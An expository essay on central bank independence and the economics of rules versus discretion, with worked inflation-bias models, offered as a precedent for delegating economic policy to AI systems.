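# Central bank independence as a precedent for delegating economic policy to AI systems

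## What central bank independence is and how it spread

A central bank issues a country's money and sets the short-term interest rate on which banks base most of their other rates. Central bank independence means that the bank's own officials choose that rate. A legislature or government gives them the task, then gives up the power to overrule individual decisions or dismiss officials over a policy disagreement. In the United States, the United Kingdom and the euro area, an appointed committee sets interest rates, while elected politicians still decide taxes, benefits and public spending.

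An AI policymaker would be an AI system that designs, proposes or sets economic rules, such as an interest rate, a tax schedule or the rules of a market. Researchers have already tried such systems in simulated economies. Advocates of giving them real authority can cite central banks as a precedent, because democracies have long let people whom voters cannot remove make decisions that affect every household. The economic theory behind central bank independence also seems to leave room for a machine. In 1994 the Stanford economist Robert Hall, commenting on Debelle and Fischer's *How Independent Should a Central Bank Be*, observed that a government could give its central bankers independence and suitable incentives, or treat them as "technicians, charged with maximizing the objective function we assign them". (An objective function is a formula that scores outcomes.) He added that there is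 no difference between the two in theory. Actual central banks rely on much that this theory leaves out, such as careers, reputations, fixed terms and the discomfort of a public hearing. Which reasons for trusting a central bank depend on the delegate being human?

### From the policy rate to prices

In Britain, monetary policy starts with Bank Rate, the interest that the Bank of England pays commercial banks on money they leave with it overnight. *About a rate of (general) interest* (Burr and Willems, 2024) explains that a commercial bank that can earn Bank Rate without risk has no reason to lend to anyone for less, so Bank Rate becomes a floor under other overnight rates. According to the Federal Reserve's *Monetary Policy*, the Fed steers the federal funds rate, at which banks lend to one another overnight, by changing the interest it pays on banks' reserves.

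The interest rate on a two-year mortgage depends on where lenders expect the policy rate to go over those two years, plus a margin for risk. Changes in expectations can therefore move borrowing costs by more than the central bank has moved its own rate. Between December 2021 and June 2022, Bank Rate rose by 0.9 percentage points, while longer-term British government borrowing rates rose by about 1.7, in part because traders expected further increases in Bank Rate. Expected inflation also affects whether people save or spend. A saver who earns 2 percent interest but expects prices to rise by 5 percent expects to lose about 3 percent in purchasing power, and so has a reason to spend the money now.

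When borrowing costs rise, spending falls. Burr and Willems cite survey evidence that British borrowers cut their spending by £50 for every extra £100 of mortgage payments, while savers are less likely to spend what they gain. Firms drop investments that are no longer profitable. House and share prices tend to fall, and the pound tends to rise, which makes British exports more expensive abroad. With less demand, firms produce less and employ fewer people. Higher unemployment holds down wages, so firms' costs, and eventually prices, rise more slowly. A cut in the policy rate has the opposite effects.

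A central bank's ability to affect output and employment depends on prices being slow to change. Before the pandemic, only about 20 percent of British prices changed in a given month, and employers typically reset wages once a year. If every price adjusted at once, a rate cut would raise prices and leave output unchanged. Prices do adjust eventually, so a central bank can affect output and employment for a while but cannot make a country permanently richer by keeping interest rates low.

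Prices adjust slowly, which also explains much of the delay. Households on fixed-rate mortgages pay more only when their deals end, firms plan large investments well ahead, and wages are usually reset once a year. Economists agree that the delay is long, but their estimates of its length differ. An older rule of thumb, from a model in the Bank of England's *The transmission mechanism of monetary policy*, was that a rate change has its largest effect on output after about one year and on inflation after about two. Havranek and Rusnak (2013) collected 67 studies and found that prices reach their lowest point 29 months after a rate rise on average, and 25 to 50 months after it in developed economies. Enzinger, Gechert and colleagues collected 409 studies, the most so far, in *Interest rate hikes are less powerful in reducing inflation than conventional wisdom suggests*. They put the peak effect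 on output at about two years and on prices at four to five.

The gap arises partly because the figures measure different things. Inflation is the speed at which prices rise, so an interest rate rise can have its greatest effect on inflation well before the price level has fallen furthest below where it would have been. Bobasu, Ciccarelli and colleagues (2025), in *Empirical benchmarks for ESCB models*, found that the models European central banks use also give about two years for output and four for prices. Their empirical benchmark comes from Enzinger and colleagues' collection, so the two works share data. Individual estimates can differ considerably from these figures. One that Burr and Willems report for the UK has the price level responding fully after a year, before output does.

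The effects may be small as well as slow. Enzinger and colleagues found that researchers tend to publish results that are statistically significant and fit the theory. After correcting for this, they estimate that a rise of one percentage point in the interest rate lowers output by about 0.25 percent at its peak and prices by about 0.15 percent. The uncorrected averages were about 1 percent and 0.75 percent.

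In Burr and Willems's UK estimates, unemployment peaks about eighteen months after a rate rise. A government that raises rates eighteen months before an election therefore faces voters when the effect on unemployment is greatest and, on the longer estimates, when most of the effect on prices is still to come. A rate cut raises employment before it raises inflation. In the 2017 speech *Central Bank Independence in Retrospect*, Debelle named the temptation to overstimulate the economy before an election as one of the main motives for independence. The delay also makes any central bank hard to judge, since this year's inflation partly reflects decisions made two or more years ago, perhaps by other people.

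### Principals, agents and two kinds of independence

Economists often describe a government and its central bank as a principal, which delegates a task, and an agent, which carries it out. Voters are the first principal. They delegate to a legislature and a government, which delegate to the bank. In most such relationships, the principal worries that the agent knows more and wants something different, so it writes a contract, monitors the agent and punishes failure. In central banking, the principal also has reason to distrust itself. Governments that promise low inflation are tempted to break the promise once people have relied on it, a problem economists call time inconsistency. A central bank that the government could redirect at will would give no protection against that temptation.

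The principal therefore steers the bank mostly in advance, through a legal mandate that sets the bank's goals and their order of priority. Debelle and Fischer distinguished two kinds of independence that a mandate can leave to the bank. A bank has goal independence if it can set the final aims of monetary policy, for example by deciding that stable output matters more than stable prices. It has instrument independence if it can choose how to pursue its aims, whether or not it set those aims itself.

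Debelle and Fischer used New Zealand as their example of instrument independence alone. Its government agreed a precise inflation goal with the Reserve Bank of New Zealand, and the bank chose how to reach it. Their example of considerable goal independence was the United States, where the law is vague. Congress has told the Federal Reserve to promote "maximum employment, stable prices, and moderate long-term interest rates", without ranking these goals or setting a figure for any of them. The Fed's rate-setting committee decided that stable prices meant inflation of 2 percent a year. A central bank ordered to make the money stock grow at a given rate would have neither kind of independence, and Debelle and Fischer remarked that a fully specified rule would need only "a technical institute" to carry it out.

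Lastra (2025), in *Central Banking in a Time of Crisis*, writes that independent central banks can seldom choose their own objectives because statutes define them. This is true of the Fed in that it could not drop employment from its aims. But a statute that names a goal without defining it leaves the central bank to define it, so goal independence is a matter of degree.

Debelle and Fischer thought a central bank should have as little freedom as possible to choose its own goal. Every theory they reviewed assumed that the bank is given a definite goal, and they found no reason in any of them for letting the bank choose it. They also feared that a bank cut off from political pressure would concentrate on inflation and pay too little attention to recessions. They thought central bankers should answer to elected representatives for how deep a recession they accept in exchange for steadier prices.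 Debelle still held 23 years later that politicians should set the goal, and that the bank should decide how to pursue it and account for the result.

### A short history

In the Supreme Court's *Trump v. Cook* (2026), Chief Justice Roberts traced American central banking to the Revolutionary War. The Continental Congress had printed so much money to pay for the war that its currency was almost worthless, and it realised that it would have to "tie its own hands". The Bank of North America followed in 1781. The government and private investors jointly owned it, but its directors answered only to the private stockholders. In 1791, at Alexander Hamilton's urging, Congress chartered the First Bank of the United States on a similar plan. Hamilton wanted the bank under private direction because he thought even a suspicion of political manipulation would weaken its credit.

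Politicians kept control of the banks' charters. They let the First Bank's charter expire in 1811 and founded a Second Bank in 1816, but President Jackson vetoed the renewal of its charter in 1832. Neither bank was responsible for steering inflation and employment with a policy rate, as modern central banks are, so they are precedents for keeping politicians from controlling the currency but for little else in the present arrangement.

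Congress created the Federal Reserve in 1913 and restructured it in 1933 and 1935. Commercial banks own its twelve regional banks, and seven governors oversee them. The president appoints the governors with the Senate's consent for staggered 14-year terms and may remove them only "for cause". DLA Piper's *Supreme Court overrules Humphrey's Executor, upholds Federal Reserve independence* (2026) reports that the Court left this protection in place in *Cook* on the same day it ended similar protection for the heads of most other independent agencies.

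Secure tenure did not make the Fed independent in practice. According to Lastra, the government used the Fed to help finance both world wars. The Fed gained independence through the Accord of March 1951, an agreement with the Treasury whose stated purpose was to "minimize monetization of the public debt", which means creating money to buy the government's bonds. From then on the Fed made monetary policy on its own authority, while Congress kept the power to write its mandate and the Treasury continued to manage the debt. Even so, the Fed lost control of inflation in the 1970s and regained it only under Paul Volcker, who became chairman in 1979. The statutory protection from dismissal was in place throughout, which is a reason to be cautious about crediting low inflation to the law alone.

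West Germany founded the Bundesbank in 1957. The law required it to maintain the value of the currency, and to support the government's economic programme when this did not conflict with that duty. The Bundesbank did not have to account for its conduct to the legislature. Debelle and Fischer admired its inflation record but thought this lack of accountability was a fault. The record nevertheless became some of the main evidence cited for making other central banks independent.

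With its 1989 reform, New Zealand came closer than any other country had to an actual contract between principal and agent. The government negotiated a written goal with the central bank, allowing for supply shocks such as a jump in import costs, and let the bank choose how to meet it. In exchange, the bank's governor became directly accountable for any failure to meet the goal.

Britain reached a similar division of labour in two steps. It adopted an inflation target in the early 1990s, but ministers continued to set interest rates until 1997, when the government gave that power to the Bank of England. The finance minister, called the Chancellor of the Exchequer, still sets the target, which is now 2 percent. Subject to meeting that target, the Bank must also support the government's aims for growth and employment. Debelle points out that people often confuse inflation targets with independence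 because many countries adopted both at about the same time. The British sequence shows that a country can have an inflation target without an independent central bank, and it makes it harder to say which of the two brought inflation down.

The European Central Bank has the strongest legal footing of these institutions. The Maastricht Treaty of 1992 made price stability the bank's primary objective and support for the European Union's general economic policies its secondary one. The treaty also protects the bank from political instruction and forbids it to finance governments directly. Member states kept control of taxation and spending, but they can change the bank's mandate only by changing the treaty, whereas the British Parliament and the US Congress can change their own central banks' mandates by ordinary law.

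In 1994, Debelle and Fischer listed Chile, France, Mexico, New Zealand and Venezuela among the countries that had strengthened their central banks' independence. In *Central Bank Independence*, Fraser (1994), then governor of Australia's central bank, noted similar reforms in the former communist economies of eastern Europe. Many of the new laws followed what Lastra calls the narrow model, in which a single agency has price stability as its primary objective and the interest rate as its main instrument.

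The inflation of the 1970s made governments more open to central bank independence, and academic work on why governments inflate gave them an argument for it. The Maastricht Treaty also required independence of any country that wanted to join the monetary union, and the International Monetary Fund often made it a condition of its loans. Governments that wanted the euro or a loan had reason to pass the law whatever they thought of the theory, so the number of countries that adopted independence is weak evidence that it works.

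A country could also bind its government to low inflation without an independent central bank. Milton Friedman opposed the Fed's independence and wanted a monetary rule written into law. Margaret Thatcher's governments committed themselves to stable prices but kept control of interest rates. Other possible commitments included a fixed exchange rate and a constitutional amendment.

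## Why governments break their own inflation promises, and what fixed rules can do

Friedman wanted a monetary rule because he thought central bankers knew too little about the economy, and bent too easily to political pressure, to be trusted with discretion. A rule fixes policy in advance, either as a constant or as a stated response to events, while discretion lets the policymaker choose whatever looks best at each moment. Barro (1984) points out in *Rules versus Discretion* that Friedman's kind of argument gives no reason to bind a policymaker who is intelligent and well-meaning. Fischer (1988) likewise notes in *Rules Versus Discretion in Monetary Policy* that if a rule would steady the economy, a policymaker with discretion could follow it and still drop it when circumstances changed. Until 1977, discretion therefore looked at least as good as any rule.

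### Why a benevolent government still breaks its promise

*Rules Rather than Discretion* (Kydland and Prescott, 1977) showed that a policymaker does worse by choosing the best policy at each date than by keeping to a suitable rule, even if the policymaker wants exactly what the public wants and knows the size and timing of each policy's effects. This is because people forecast policy and act on their forecasts. Workers negotiating next year's wages, for example, try to anticipate what the central bank will do. An engineer can recalculate a rocket's best course every second because the rocket's behaviour does not depend on forecasts of later commands.

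In the 1970s many economists hoped to run economic policy with optimal control theory, the mathematics engineers use to steer rockets. Kydland and Prescott set out to show that this would work even when people form expectations sensibly. They noticed early on that the method did not find the best policy, but at first they considered this a minor problem. They eventually concluded that economists should not use control theory to plan policy at all.

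Their examples from outside monetary policy include flood plains and patents. A government may want nobody to live on a flood plain, but people move there because they expect it to build levees once they have. A government also offers patents to encourage inventions, but would gain by cancelling them once the inventions exist. Taxes on savings raise the same difficulty. These are all cases of time inconsistency, in which a government gains by making a promise but would also gain by breaking it once people have acted on it.

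Governments can break their inflation promises even when they take the whole future into account, as Kydland and Prescott's policymaker does. This happens because nothing makes next year's policymaker consider how next year's policy, if people foresee it, affects what people do this year. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott's Contribution to Dynamic Macroeconomics* (2004), written when the two won the Nobel prize in economics, explains that one has to treat present and future policymakers as separate players in a game, even if the same person holds the office throughout.

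Everyone can lose even when everyone wants the same thing. Stokey (2003), in *"Rules vs. Discretion" After Twenty-Five Years*, identifies two conditions for this. People must base their decisions on the policy they expect, and they must ignore some of the effects of those decisions on others. A worker who asks for a higher wage, for example, thinks about the cost of living and not about total employment. So even households with identical tastes do not act as a team, and the government is tempted to mislead them for their collective good.

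Better information would not solve the problem. Kydland and Prescott also considered a policymaker who estimates a model of the economy, chooses the best policy, watches people adapt and estimates the model again. In most of their examples, the process settled on the same inferior policy that a fully informed policymaker with discretion would choose. In some fairly plausible examples, it never settled, and trying to stabilise the economy made it less stable.

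### Deriving the inflation bias

Kydland and Prescott presented the monetary case mainly with a diagram. Barro and Gordon (1981), in *A Positive Theory of Monetary Policy in a Natural-Rate Model*, developed it into an explanation of why inflation had been so high in recent years. They wrote their model in terms of unemployment. Written in terms of output, much as Fischer writes it, the argument needs only two equations. The first describes how the economy behaves:

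y = b(π − πᵉ) + ε

Here y is the output gap, the percentage by which output exceeds its normal level. Inflation is π, and πᵉ is the inflation people expected when they agreed wages. If prices rise faster than people expected, wages turn out to be low compared with what firms can charge, so firms hire more workers and produce more. The number b measures how strongly output responds to surprise inflation. The last term, ε, is an unforeseeable shock that averages zero. A jump in oil prices would make it negative.

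The second equation gives society's loss, which the policymaker tries to keep small:

loss = ½[π² + λ(y − k)²]

Inflation above or below zero adds to the loss, and so does output above or below a target, k. The number λ is the weight on output relative to inflation. Because both terms are squared, one large miss adds more to the loss than several small ones of the same total size. The target k is greater than zero, which means the policymaker wants output above its normal level. Barro and Gordon give a benevolent reason for this. Income taxes and unemployment benefits discourage some worthwhile work, so people produce less than they would collectively prefer.

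People first agree wages on the basis of πᵉ. The shock then arrives, and the policymaker sees it and chooses inflation. A real central bank sets an interest rate and waits a year or more for that to affect prices, but leaving this out keeps the algebra short.

By the time the policymaker acts, expectations are already settled. A little more inflation raises the first part of the loss at a rate of π. It also raises output by b for each point of inflation, which changes the second part at a rate of λb(y − k). The policymaker's best choice is where these two effects cancel out:

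π + λb[b(π − πᵉ) + ε − k] = 0

Solving for inflation gives

π = [λb²πᵉ + λb(k − ε)] / (1 + λb²)

The people who agree wages understand the policymaker's position. They cannot foresee the shock, so they predict the inflation that the policymaker would choose if the shock were zero. Their prediction is right on average only if

πᵉ = [λb²πᵉ + λbk] / (1 + λb²), and therefore πᵉ = λbk

Putting this back into the policymaker's choice gives inflation under discretion:

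π = λbk − [λb / (1 + λb²)]ε

The term λbk is the inflation bias, the extra average inflation that results from deciding afresh each period. The other term is the response to shocks, which lets inflation rise a little when output falls. Output is y = ε/(1 + λb²), which averages zero, so the policymaker who wanted output above normal gets it only when there is a favorable shock.

Suppose that b = 1, λ = 0.5 and k = 4, so the policymaker wants output to be 4 percent above normal. With no shock, the policymaker's best choice of inflation is then (πᵉ + 4)/3. If people expect zero inflation, the policymaker chooses 1.33 percent and raises output 1.33 percent above normal. If people see this coming and expect 1.33 percent, the policymaker chooses 1.78 percent. The policymaker chooses the rate people expect only when they expect 2 percent, because at that point the harm from any further inflation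 would outweigh the benefit of the extra output. Average inflation is 2 percent, and average output is the same as it would have been with no inflation.

This derivation does not require the policymaker to be a person. A program that minimised the same loss afresh each period would also produce 2 percent inflation if people understood how it worked.

### Strict rules and rules with exceptions

How much a rule would help depends on the shocks. Suppose they have a variance of 9, so that a typical shock moves output by about 3 percent. Under discretion, inflation is 2 − ε/3 and the output gap is 2ε/3. When a shock of −3 arrives, the policymaker lets inflation rise from 2 to 3 percent, and output falls by 2 percent instead of 3. The expected loss is

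½[4 + 1 + 0.5(4 + 16)] = 7.5

The first 4 is the square of average inflation, and the 1 is the variance of inflation. In the inner bracket, the 4 is the variance of output, and the 16 is the squared gap between average output and its target.

A strict rule would always keep inflation at zero. People would expect zero inflation, the bias would disappear, and each shock would have its full effect on output. The expected loss would be ½[0.5(9 + 16)], or 6.25. The best rule is contingent, meaning that it specifies in advance how the policymaker should respond to each shock. It sets inflation at −ε/3, the same response as under discretion but without the 2 percent bias, and its expected loss is 5.5.

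| Policy | Inflation | Output gap | Expected loss, shock variance 9 | Expected loss, shock variance 24 | Expected loss, shock variance 36 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discretion | 2 − ε/3 | 2ε/3 | 7.5 | 10 | 12 |
| Strict zero-inflation rule | 0 | ε | 6.25 | 10 | 13 |
| Best contingent rule | −ε/3 | 2ε/3 | 5.5 | 8 | 10 |

If σ² is the variance of the shocks, the expected loss is 6 + σ²/6 under discretion and 4 + σ²/4 under the strict rule. The strict rule is therefore worse once the variance exceeds 24, when a typical shock is about 5 percent of output, the size of a severe recession. This threshold depends heavily on k. If the policymaker wanted output only 2 percent above normal, average inflation under discretion would be 1 percent, and the strict rule would be worse once the variance exceeded 6. The case for a strict rule is strongest when the policymaker is very tempted to inflate and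 shocks are small.

Fischer thought the ability to respond to unforeseen events was one of the best arguments for discretion. If people suddenly want to hold more cash, for instance, a central bank can supply it so that millions of firms and workers don't have to change their prices and wages.

A contingent rule would combine this flexibility with low inflation, but someone would have to describe every relevant shock in advance, and outsiders would need to be able to tell whether the policymaker had followed the rule. Barro doubted that outsiders could tell. A legitimate exception can look just like a broken promise, and a policymaker who has allowed high inflation will want to blame an emergency. He preferred a simple rule with exceptions only for unmistakable events such as major wars. The gold standard, under which governments promised to exchange their currency for gold at a fixed price,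 had worked roughly this way. Governments tended to suspend it in wartime, and Barro thought that returning to the old price afterwards helped keep the promise credible.

A government can change or ignore a rule even after writing it into law, so the rule binds only to the extent that doing so would harm the government. Fischer recounts that Britain's Bank Act of 1844 strictly limited the notes that the Bank of England could issue without gold to back them. In several crises the Bank exceeded the limit to keep lending, and Parliament typically excused it afterwards. In the United States, the Gold Standard Act did not protect people who held gold, or contracts that promised payment in gold, when the government changed policy in 1933.

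### From money growth to the Taylor rule

The modern debate over monetary rules began with the Chicago economist Henry Simons, who in 1936 called for "definite, stable, legislative rules of the game". According to Fischer, Simons considered having the government fix the quantity of money but worried that velocity, the number of times a unit of money is spent in a year, could change sharply. A fixed quantity of money could then support very different amounts of spending. Simons therefore preferred, at least for a transitional period, to tell the central bank to keep the price level stable.

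Friedman wanted a rule about something the Fed could control more directly, and by 1960 he was proposing that the quantity of money grow at a constant rate. His main reason was that monetary policy takes effect after a long and variable delay, so a response to today's recession may arrive during the next boom. Fischer answered that a long delay is no obstacle if the central bank can predict it. An unpredictable delay is a reason to respond more cautiously, but seldom a reason not to respond.

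In *Monetary Policy Structures* (1984), a talk to members of Congress, Friedman asked them to imagine that the Fed had taken his advice twenty years earlier and increased the money stock by 3 percent a year. The Fed would have become a modest accounting agency, he said, and "you might as well replace it with a computer". He had come to believe that the Fed would never adopt the rule because its officials would not choose a policy that made them unimportant. By then he wanted to go further than this rule, by abolishing the Fed and passing a constitutional amendment to stop the government from creating any more currency or bank reserves.

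Near the end of his life, Friedman still liked the idea of a computer controlling the money supply. In a *Wall Street Journal* interview that the economist Greg Mankiw reproduced in *Mac or PC?* (2007), he said that it "depends very much on how the computer is programmed". He had in mind a program that would increase M2, a measure of money that includes cash and most bank deposits, by about 3 to 5 percent a year. He accepted that a wise and talented manager would sometimes do better, but thought this would be rare.

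Friedman's computer is a weaker precedent for an AI policymaker than it may seem. It would have had no goal and made no judgements, and anyone could have predicted its decisions years ahead. An AI system that chose interest rates to minimise a loss would be more like Kydland and Prescott's policymaker, who has discretion and uses it intelligently.

Money-growth targets had a poor record. In 1975 Congress required the Fed to announce targets a year ahead. Friedman complained that the Fed evaded the requirement by starting each new target from wherever the money stock had ended up, and by keeping several definitions of money to switch between. From October 1979 until late 1982, the Fed said it was aiming at money growth. Barro saw no noticeable improvement in the steadiness of money growth in the figures for this period, though interest rates had fluctuated more than ever before.

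Velocity would have caused trouble for Friedman's rule even if the Fed had really tried it. In the early 1980s, American banks began to offer current accounts that paid interest, which gave people a reason to keep more money in the bank for the same amount of spending. Friedman estimated that velocity fell by 11 percent as a result. If the Fed had increased the money stock by only 3 percent during this time, total spending would have fallen by about 8 percent. Instead, money grew faster from 1982 to 1983 than at any other time since the war. Friedman adjusted his forecasts for the new accounts but still expected inflation of 6 to 8 percent by the end of 1984, and spoke of about 10 percent in 1985. Consumer prices rose by less than 4 percent in 1985.

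Fischer considered unstable velocity the strongest argument against constant money growth, especially since central banks can predict some of the changes in velocity. The Bundesbank avoided part of the problem by setting a new money target each year from a forecast of velocity. This made its policy more practical, but the policy was no longer the kind of rule that Friedman could have given to a computer. Friedman later admired what the Fed had achieved with discretion. In Taylor's *An Interview with Milton Friedman*, he looked at charts of money growth and output and said it was as if the Fed had installed "a new and improved thermostatic controller in the 1990s".

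His interviewer, the Stanford economist John Taylor, had proposed the best-known rule that does work like a thermostat. In *Discretion versus Policy Rules in Practice* (1993), Taylor suggested that this formula described the Fed's recent decisions well:

interest rate = 2 + π + 0.5(π − 2) + 0.5y

The Taylor rule gives an interest rate of 4 percent when inflation is 2 percent and output is normal, and 7.5 percent when inflation is 4 percent and output is 1 percent above normal. Each extra point of inflation raises the rate by a point and a half, so borrowing becomes more expensive even after allowing for inflation. The rule does not depend on velocity, and it responds to events, as the best contingent rule does. But it responds only to inflation and the output gap, and statisticians may revise their estimates of the gap for years. Taylor thought that using the rule required judgement and that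 policymakers could not leave it to a computer.

Republicans in the US House of Representatives tried to give such rules legal force. Their bills would have required the Fed to publish a rule for its interest rate and explain how it differed from Taylor's formula. The House passed versions in 2015 and 2017, but neither became law. The Daily Signal's *Much More to Friedman Than Rule-Based Monetary Policy*, an opinion piece, credits Friedman's proposal with keeping conservatives interested in restraining the Fed in this way. The bills were much milder than anything Friedman proposed, because the Fed would have written its own rule and could have departed from it after giving reasons.

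Fischer had warned in 1988 that economists had no model good enough to justify writing a rule of this kind into law. He recommended years of public discussion first, and a procedure for amending the rule. He thought central banks could meanwhile use simple rules as a guide to policy. In 2017 the Fed began to include in its reports to Congress the interest rates that several rules would imply, without promising to follow any of them. *Inflation Targeting as a Monetary Policy Rule* (Svensson 1998) treats inflation targets as a kind of rule too, although they leave the central bank its instrument independence.

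### Reputation as a substitute for commitment

Governments keep many promises that no law could force them to keep. Barro's example is government debt. A country that defaults will find it harder to borrow again, and he thought this was the main reason countries without formal collateral kept paying. Barro and Gordon (1983), in *Rules, Discretion and Reputation in a Model of Monetary Policy*, asked whether a policymaker's reputation could keep inflation low in the same way.

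They supposed that people believe the policymaker's promise as long as inflation in the previous period was what they had expected. If the policymaker surprises them, they stop believing the promise for one period and expect the inflation that discretion would produce. Then they trust the policymaker again. The policymaker has to compare the gain from surprising people now with the harm from a period of distrust later.

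In the worked example, with no shocks, the loss is 4 in each period when the policymaker promises zero inflation and delivers it. If the policymaker breaks the promise and chooses inflation of 1.33 percent, the loss falls to 2.67, a gain of 1.33. In the next period people expect 2 percent inflation and get it, and the loss is 6, which is 2 more than if the policymaker had kept the promise. Keeping the promise is therefore worthwhile if the policymaker gives next period's loss at least two thirds of the weight of today's.

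Barro and Gordon assumed that the benefit of surprise inflation keeps growing in proportion to the surprise, which makes the temptation stronger. In their model, no policymaker who values the future even slightly less than the present can credibly promise zero inflation. The lowest rate they can credibly promise is (1 − q)/(1 + q) times the rate under discretion, where q is the weight the policymaker puts on the next period. If discretion would produce 10 percent inflation, the lowest credible rate is about half a percent when q is 0.9 and about 3.3 percent when q is 0.5.

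A patient government therefore has much less need for a rule. A government that may lose the next election has less reason to protect a reputation that its successor would enjoy. Fischer suggested that this may be one reason the law tries to shield central banks from political pressure, since a central bank with a longer horizon could build a reputation that serves the same purpose as a rule. He pointed out that Germany, Japan and Switzerland had achieved low inflation with central banks that had discretion.

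The theory of reputation is less complete than this suggests. If everyone knows when the policymaker's last period will be, people will expect surprise inflation to be attempted then, because the policymaker will have no reputation left to protect. Restraint in the period before therefore can't win any trust, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier period, back to the first. The assumption that distrust lasts a single period is also arbitrary. A longer period of distrust would support lower inflation, and Barro and Gordon admitted that they had no satisfactory way to say which outcome would occur. Fischer found it hard to see how millions of households could agree on a punishment.

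Other economists, including David Backus and John Driffill, assumed instead that the public does not know whether the policymaker is tough or weak. A weak policymaker then imitates a tough one for a long time and eventually lets inflation rise, at a moment determined partly by chance. Fischer thought the idea elegant but could not believe that a central bank would choose inflation at random.

A reputation also depends on what people can observe. Stokey discusses work by Andrew Atkeson and Patrick Kehoe in which a central bank can either fix its exchange rate or aim at a rate of money growth. Anyone can see whether it has kept a promise about the exchange rate. Under a money-growth policy, people see only the resulting inflation. Because inflation also depends on luck, they sometimes lose trust in a central bank that has done nothing wrong. A central bank that cannot bind itself may therefore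 prefer to fix the exchange rate, even if this makes inflation somewhat less stable.

### Do policymakers really want the extra output?

The inflation bias is λbk, so it exists only if k is greater than zero. Alan Blinder, a Princeton economist who was vice chairman of the Fed from 1994 to 1996, argued that central bankers aim at the normal level of output because they know that aiming higher would only cause inflation. If he is right, k is zero and the bias disappears.

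Bennett McCallum objected on different grounds in *Two Fallacies Concerning Central Bank Independence* (1995). He argued that a central bank's average inflation rate need not depend on how strongly it responds to booms and recessions. The bank could therefore respond to shocks exactly as a discretionary policymaker does, but without the inflation bias. In the worked example, it would choose inflation of −ε/3 instead of 2 − ε/3.

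McCallum's central banker knows that the extra 2 percent achieves nothing on average, but so does Kydland and Prescott's policymaker. Once people expect low inflation, a small surprise would still do some good, and McCallum's central banker would have to turn down that benefit every time, perhaps out of concern for reputation. Blinder's objection is stronger if his description of central bankers is accurate, because they would have no such benefit to turn down.

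The usual reply is that the temptation comes from politicians. Fischer noted that a government facing elections may want output above normal even if central bankers do not. A government may also want surprise inflation because it reduces the real value of government debt. Barro and Gordon estimated that, with US public debt of about $1 trillion in 1981, each percentage point of surprise inflation was worth about $10 billion to the government, more than the roughly $8 billion it received that year through the Fed from creating money. They noted that the estimate should really include only privately held debt, about $700 billion, which lowers it to $7 billion.

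On this view, Blinder's experience may support independence, because he worked at an institution that Congress had protected from elections. His experience is weak evidence of what a finance minister would do with control of interest rates. But the reply also makes the theory less surprising. Kydland and Prescott showed that a government could produce too much inflation even if it wanted only what was best for its citizens. A government that inflates to win an election or reduce its debts has a conflict of interest with its citizens, which is plainly a problem even without game theory. The evidence on independence is the place to look for how much such pressure raises inflation.

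History gives the theory mixed support. Barro and Gordon's model implies that inflation should rise when the normal rate of unemployment rises, because policymakers then have more to gain from surprise inflation. They noted that both had risen in the United States in the ten to fifteen years before they wrote. But Fischer pointed out that Britain and the United States had deliberately lowered prices after the Napoleonic Wars, the American Civil War and the First World War to restore the old price of gold. Their large war debts should have made inflation tempting. He thought the theory needed to explain why governments had resisted that temptation so often before the 1920s, and why some countries resisted it better than others.

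The inflation of the 1970s may also have been a mistake. Stokey thinks many of the worst policy failures came from incompetence or pressure from interest groups, and suggests the 1970s may be an example. *Institutions for Monetary Stability* criticises earlier work on central bank design, including Debelle and Fischer's, for assuming that inflation bias is the main problem. It proposes giving the central bank complete independence over both its goals and its instruments, so that policymakers can quickly use advances in economics.

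If mistakes caused the inflation, the case for a fixed rule is less clear. Stokey revived Friedman's argument that a rule can protect the public from bad policymakers. In her model, far-sighted and short-sighted governments alternate at random, and a simple rule is worthwhile if short-sighted ones are common enough, because it restrains them a great deal and the far-sighted ones only a little. But a rule preserves the mistakes of the people who wrote it. If Congress had written Friedman's money-growth rule into the constitution in 1980, the Fed could not have adjusted when the new bank accounts reduced the velocity of money.

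Blinder's objection also suggests a way to avoid the bias without a rule. In the worked example, suppose society still wants output 4 percent above normal but lets a central banker who aims only for normal output set inflation. This person would choose inflation of −ε/3, and society's expected loss would be 5.5, the same as under the best contingent rule. Nobody would have to list every possible shock in advance, but the government would have to find such a person and then resist interfering.

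## Choosing the central banker's preferences or rewards

A central banker who never wants output above normal would remove the inflation bias, but a government may not be able to find one. Rogoff (1985), in *The Optimal Degree of Commitment to an Intermediate Monetary Target*, showed that society can still do better by delegating monetary policy to someone whose priorities differ from its own. This person may want extra output, as the public does, but must give inflation more weight relative to output than the public does. Economists call such a person a conservative central banker, whatever his or her politics.

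### A banker who minds inflation more than the public does

Society in the worked example puts a weight of 0.5 on output, and with a shock variance of 9 its expected loss is 7.5 under discretion and 5.5 under the best contingent rule. Suppose the government appoints a banker whose weight on output, w, is only 0.2. With k equal to 4, the inflation bias is 4w, so average inflation falls from 2 percent to 0.8 percent. The banker also responds less to shocks, choosing inflation of 0.8 − ε/6. After a shock of −3, inflation rises to 1.3 percent and output falls by 2.5 percent. A policymaker with society's preferences would have limited the fall to 2 percent. By society's own standards, the expected loss is

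½[0.64 + 0.25 + 0.5(16 + 6.25)] ≈ 6.01

The variance of output rises from 4 under discretion to 6.25, but the fall in average inflation is worth more.

The best weight lies somewhere between zero and society's own. When b = 1, it solves

wk² = (λ − w)σ² / (1 + w)³

The left side is the harm from the extra average inflation when w rises a little, and the right side is the benefit of a better response to shocks. If w equals society's 0.5, the right side is zero because the banker already responds to shocks as society would like. A slightly more conservative banker would then lower average inflation with almost no harm to the response to shocks. If w is zero, the left side is zero, and society would gain from a banker who cared at least a little about output. In the example, the best weight is about 0.14 and the loss is 5.96. This banker cares about seven times as much about inflation as about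 output, while society cares twice as much. Rogoff accordingly described the ideal weight on inflation as large but finite. If the variance of the shocks were 36, the best w would be about 0.26, because a banker who gives output little weight does more harm when shocks are large.

In a 1986 talk, *Social Institutions for Overcoming Monetary Policy Credibility Problems*, Rogoff gave the example of a country that suddenly needs money to prepare for a war. It might want inflation to reduce the real value of its debts, and a central bank that cared only about inflation would refuse to help. Even in ordinary times, Congress may complain that the banker keeps interest rates too high. Rogoff expected Congress to reappoint the banker anyway, because people expect lower inflation when they know the banker will be in charge next year.

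The economist Matthew Canzoneri objected that the public can never be certain of a central banker's preferences. Rogoff replied that certainty is unnecessary if the government can choose from a group whose members tend to be conservative. He thought a candidate's career, past statements and even friendships with other bankers would give evidence of their preferences. In a later retrospective, Rogoff (2021) worried that central banks had become too rigid, complaining of an "inflation-targeting evangelism" that left too little flexibility for events nobody had planned for.

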